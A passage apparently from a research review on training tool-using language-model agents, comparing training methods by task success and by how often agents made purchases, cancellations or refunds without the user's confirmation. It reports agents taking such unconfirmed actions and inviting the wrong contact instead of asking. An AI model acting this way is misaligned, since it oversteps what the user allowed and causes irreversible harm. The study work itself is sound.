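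Every variant also keeps training on good examples. A control trains on only good examples for the same 300 steps, so any difference from the control comes from the bad examples.

In an earlier round, the penalty also covered the tokens that end a tool call, and the losses had two scaling errors. Models trained with NPO or DPO then left 29 to 68% of their tool calls unclosed. The training curves did not show the problem, which appeared only when the models ran held-out tasks.

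#### Held-out results

The tests use 498 new tasks of familiar kinds, 775 harder tasks that include eight unfamiliar kinds, and 547 tasks in an online shop whose 17 tools never appear in training. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal, changes nothing else and breaks none of the three rules. The last column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds the agent made in the shop without confirmation.

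| Training | Familiar tasks | Harder tasks | Online shop | Unconfirmed actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Control | 99.4% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.0% | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 99.0% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 99.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

The good examples produced the gains in success, while the bad ones reduced success on unfamiliar tasks. Some suppressed mistakes closely resemble correct actions. For example, in one class of bad turns, the agent handles items one at a time when a tool could handle them together. Under unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to the shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

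The paper concludes that the bad examples add nothing over the control. DPO reduced unconfirmed actions from 24 to 5, so a user who worries mainly about irreversible harm might disagree. But DPO seems mostly to have restored caution that fine-tuning had removed, since the untrained model took only 7 unconfirmed actions and completed more of the shop tasks. These counts can also vary a lot between training runs, and the model trained with NPO took 16 unconfirmed actions with one random seed and 53 with another.

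Fine-tuning appears to have made the model's requests for confirmation depend on the names of the office tools. The model normally doesn't see the declarations of what each tool does. Adding these declarations to the tool descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the office trajectories reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Another version learned to decline requests that none of its tools could handle. It declined more appropriately on a separate benchmark, but its unconfirmed actions in the shop rose to 64.

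#### Two contacts with the same name

In two of the unfamiliar kinds of task, the user gives a first name that matches two contacts. The agent has to ask which person the user means before it changes anything, and even a correct guess counts as a failure. Every variant and the untrained model scored 0% on both. An early fine-tuned version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks.

The training pairs included bad turns in which the agent guessed instead of asking for missing information. Fine-tuning also seems to have helped with missing details, since success in conversations that withheld a required detail rose from 15.5% to 22.5% on a separate benchmark. But when a name matches two contacts, no detail looks missing. The paper suggests that agents need good examples of asking in this exact situation, though it doesn't test this.

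Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed all 11 models to ask about ambiguous requests, but they acted without asking in 20 to 62% of the ambiguous tasks.

### Which grid-world methods carry over

Labeling whole trajectories applies directly to language-model agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents on a model judge's reward for each trajectory, because labels for the correct action at each step are usually unavailable. Like the score-function estimator, this method needs no model of the environment.

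Researchers have also found ways to locate the harmful step. *DreamGuard* (2026) used a language model to propose the first step that would cause concrete harm, and two people reviewed each proposal. If the log didn't show which step that was, the researchers kept only the label for the whole trajectory. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) saves the environment at a decision point and tries four alternatives from there: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. It then uses the outcomes to train a controller to choose among them. This requires a sandbox that a program can restore, so it doesn't work in a live mailbox. Per-step costs like those in *TraCeS* might also work on tool logs, though none of these studies tests this.

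Selective labelling also looks promising. AgentAuditor groups similar logs and takes one example from each group, about a tenth of the data in total. In a new setting, people might label only those examples. However, Luo and colleagues already had labels for every log, so they didn't test whether this saves work. The method could also group a rare severe case with harmless ones and leave it unlabelled.

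A model trained on severity labels still needs testing on logs from other sources. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) trained a model on safety labels from one benchmark and tested it on another, where its accuracy was 61.7%.

Exact planning doesn't work for language-model agents. Without transition probabilities and a finite list of actions, the linear program can't compute $V^*$, so it can't guarantee that the task loss stays within the slack $\zeta$. A user can only measure the loss on sample tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling GPT-5.4 to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named reduced runs with unauthorised changes from 18% to 5% on 115 tasks, but it also reduced runs that reached the goal from 96% to 79%. Requiring the agent to list its intended changes before making them lowered task success by only about 4 percentage points, but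 runs with unauthorised changes fell only from 18% to 13%, a drop that could be due to chance.
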